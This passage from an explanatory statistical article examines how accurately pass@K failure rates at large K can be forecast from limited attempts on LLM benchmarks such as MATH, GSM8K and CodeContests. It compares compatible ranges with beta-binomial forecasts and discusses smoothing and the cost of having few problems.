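|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.1% | 6.73% | 0.092% to 16.8% | 183 | 6.63% to 6.83% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 19.3% | 3.14% | 0.0029% to 7.55% | 2,612 | 3.08% to 3.19% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.80% | 0.214% | 0.214% to 0.476% | 2.2 | 0.214% |
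| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 84.2% | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 1.5 | 71.3% |

The benchmarks rank differently by ratio than by percentage-point range. CodeContests has the smallest ratio, 1.5, but the widest range in percentage points, since its pass@1000 could be from 22.5% to 49.7%. For the larger model on MATH, a ratio of over 2,600 corresponds to a pass@1000 between 92.5% and almost 100%. By either measure, sixteen attempts per problem leave a large ambiguity on three of the four benchmarks.

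At n = 64, the two ends of each range nearly meet, but this isn't true of every distribution. For success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same calculation at n = 64 gives a range of 0.091% to 0.111%, so the upper end is 22% above the lower. The four cases were also chosen deliberately, and Singh and Singh make no claim about how common wide ranges are.

Problems with success rates between about 1/K and 1/n are a warning sign. A problem with a success rate of 0.005 will probably stay unsolved in 16 attempts, like an impossible one, but the model will almost certainly solve it within 1,000. However, the share of failures from such problems doesn't determine the width of the range. In a synthetic test with 128 problems, Singh and Singh kept the nine hardest the same and changed the success rates of the 119 easy ones. The width at n = 16, relative to the lower end, varied from 0.94 to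 26. It was greatest when the easy problems were spread out evenly, probably because the n moments have to describe the easy problems too, and tightly clustered ones need only a few moments, which leaves the rest to constrain the hard problems.

### One hard problem on GSM8K

GSM8K is the clearest exception. Near k = 64, practically all of the failure rate comes from the one hard problem with 13 successes in 10,000 attempts, so each further attempt multiplies the failure rate by 0.9987. If several hard problems with different success rates were responsible, the decline would slow as k grew. The steady decline shows that the hard problems have only one success rate, which determines the failure rate at k = 1,000.

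This works only when the count frequencies are known exactly. In an actual evaluation with 64 attempts per problem, the hard problem would have no successes 92% of the time, and the evaluator could not tell whether its success rate was 1%, 0.13% or zero. The narrow range in the table is what an evaluator could learn from unlimited problems of this kind, and they would learn much less from a single test on 127 problems.

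The beta-binomial fit does badly on this benchmark even with exact counts. Singh and Singh fitted it to the expected counts at n = 64 and compared its forecasts for k = 1,000 with values from the 10,000 attempts.

| Benchmark and model | Failure rate at k = 1,000 (95% interval) | Beta-binomial forecast | Forecast ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.56% (5.96% to 7.12%) | 8.73% | 1.33 |
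| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 3.04% (2.68% to 3.37%) | 4.34% | 1.43 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 68.1% (67.0% to 69.1%) | 72.3% | 1.06 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.210% (0.090% to 0.380%) | 0.0010% | 0.005 |

On GSM8K, the forecast failure rate at 1,000 attempts is about 210 times lower than the central estimate and more than 85 times lower than the lower end of the interval. The easy problems largely determine the fit, as on the earlier benchmark with two kinds of problem, and here the fit has almost no weight near the hard problem's success rate. The forecast pass@1000 is still only about 0.2 percentage points too high, at 99.999% against a measured 99.79%. On CodeContests, the ratio of the measured to the forecast failure rate is close to 1, but the forecast is off by about 4 percentage points.

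These ratios depend on how the success rates are smoothed. A problem with no success in 10,000 attempts has an observed frequency of zero, and using zero as its success rate would treat the problem as impossible. For this comparison, Singh and Singh instead used (s + 1/2)/(N + 1), where s is the number of successes in N attempts, which gives such a problem a rate of about 0.00005. Smoothing matters most on CodeContests, where 87 problems were never solved. It gives each of them about a 5% chance of success within 1,000 attempts, which lowers the failure rate at k = 1,000 from 71.3% to 67.8%. Without smoothing, the 72.3% forecast would be within one percentage point of the failure rate. Smoothing changes little on GSM8K, where every problem had at least 13 successes.

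One missing problem makes a larger difference on GSM8K. Brown and colleagues sampled 128 problems, including one with a wrong reference answer, which this model never solved. Singh and Singh analysed 127 problems, and the model solved each of them at least once, so the missing problem is evidently the one with the wrong answer. Including it would raise the failure rate at k = 1,000 from 0.21% to about 1.0%, most of which would come from that error.

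### The cost of having few problems

The compatible ranges assume that the evaluator knows the count frequencies exactly. With a hundred or so problems, the uncertainty from having few problems comes on top. Singh and Singh give a simple interval that includes it. The failure rate can't rise with k, and it can't fall faster than it would if all problems had the same success rate, so

R(n)^(K/n) ≤ R(K) ≤ R(n).

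With n = 1, K = 10 and a failure rate of 0.9, this inequality gives the range from 0.35 to 0.90 in the opening example. To use it, the evaluator computes a confidence interval for R(n) from the number of unsolved problems, then puts the interval's lower end into the left side and its upper end into the right.

The resulting interval is valid for any distribution but very wide. In simulated evaluations with 16 attempts per problem, the typical 95% interval for the failure rate at k = 1,000 ran from nearly zero to 42% for the smaller model on MATH, and from nearly zero to 90% on CodeContests. This method uses only the number of unsolved problems. Singh and Singh describe a narrower interval based on all the counts but do not compute it.

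Calculating the range directly from observed counts can make the answer look far too certain. D'Haultfœuille and Rathelot simulated firms with nine workers each and found that the estimated range usually shrank to a single point, even with samples of 10,000 firms. Random noise had pushed the estimated moments to the edge of their possible values, where only one distribution fits. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from sampling, so a narrow estimated range needs a confidence interval.

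Adding problems also improves the estimate only slowly if the forecaster assumes no particular family of distributions for the success rates. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) studies N coins tossed t times each, with t much smaller than N. The guaranteed error of the estimated distribution is proportional to the larger of 1/√(t·log N) and 1/t. Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 doubles log N, which reduces the first term by only about 30%, and the second term does not depend on N. For a benchmark with n attempts per problem, an error of about 1/n in the success rates can hide the differences among problems with rates below 1/n, and those differences determine pass@K.

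### When the theorem applies

Singh and Singh state their theorem for problems drawn at random from a larger population. A fixed set of labelled problems is formally a different case, because each problem has its own success rate and its count depends on that rate alone. In the opening example, one rerun on the same problems would show the difference, since the successes would either move around or recur on exactly the same tenth of problems. But a rerun is a second attempt at every problem, and one attempt each still gives the evaluator only a single success or failure per problem. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) proves a result about recovering an arbitrary fixed set of success rates and extends it directly to rates drawn at random.

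The theorem also assumes that attempts are independent and that every problem gets the same number of attempts, n. Adaptive allocation violates the second assumption by giving hard problems more attempts, which provides more information about them. Singh and Singh point out that adaptive allocation still can't determine pass@K at large K without a further assumption.

A stronger reply is that forecasts can be tested. The beta-binomial fit did well in the comparison by Kazdan and colleagues, and there is some reason to trust a method that keeps predicting held-out attempts. Singh and Singh accept this. Such a record supports forecasts for similar benchmarks over a similar range of k, but it doesn't show that the fitted distribution is the true one. Accuracy can also vary widely between benchmarks, with the ratios above ranging from 1.06 to 0.005 for the same method and K.

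### What each method assumes

Beta-binomial fits and line fits both use an assumption to reduce a range of possible pass@K values to a single number. A beta-binomial fit assumes a Beta distribution, whose first two moments determine α and β. These determine every later moment, including the missing ones, so the fit gives a single pass@K for any K. A line fit assumes that the slope over the fitting range continues to K.

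Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version of their fit with a separate share of impossible problems. The counts only limit that share to a range. With 100 attempts per problem on the Beta(1, 99) benchmark, for example, it could be anything from 0 to 1.3%. Anyone using the more flexible model therefore still has to assume a value in that range, and at a million attempts that assumption determines most of the forecast failure rate.

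The compatible range can also reveal a wrong assumption. For the smaller model on MATH, exact counts at n = 64 allow failure rates from 6.6% to 6.8% at k = 1,000, but the beta-binomial forecast was 8.7%. Smoothing changes the measured rate there by only about 0.2 points, so it can't explain the gap. The counts rule out the forecast, and the error came from assuming a Beta distribution. When a forecast falls inside a wide range, the counts can neither support nor refute the assumption behind it, and more attempts at the same problems are needed to test it.
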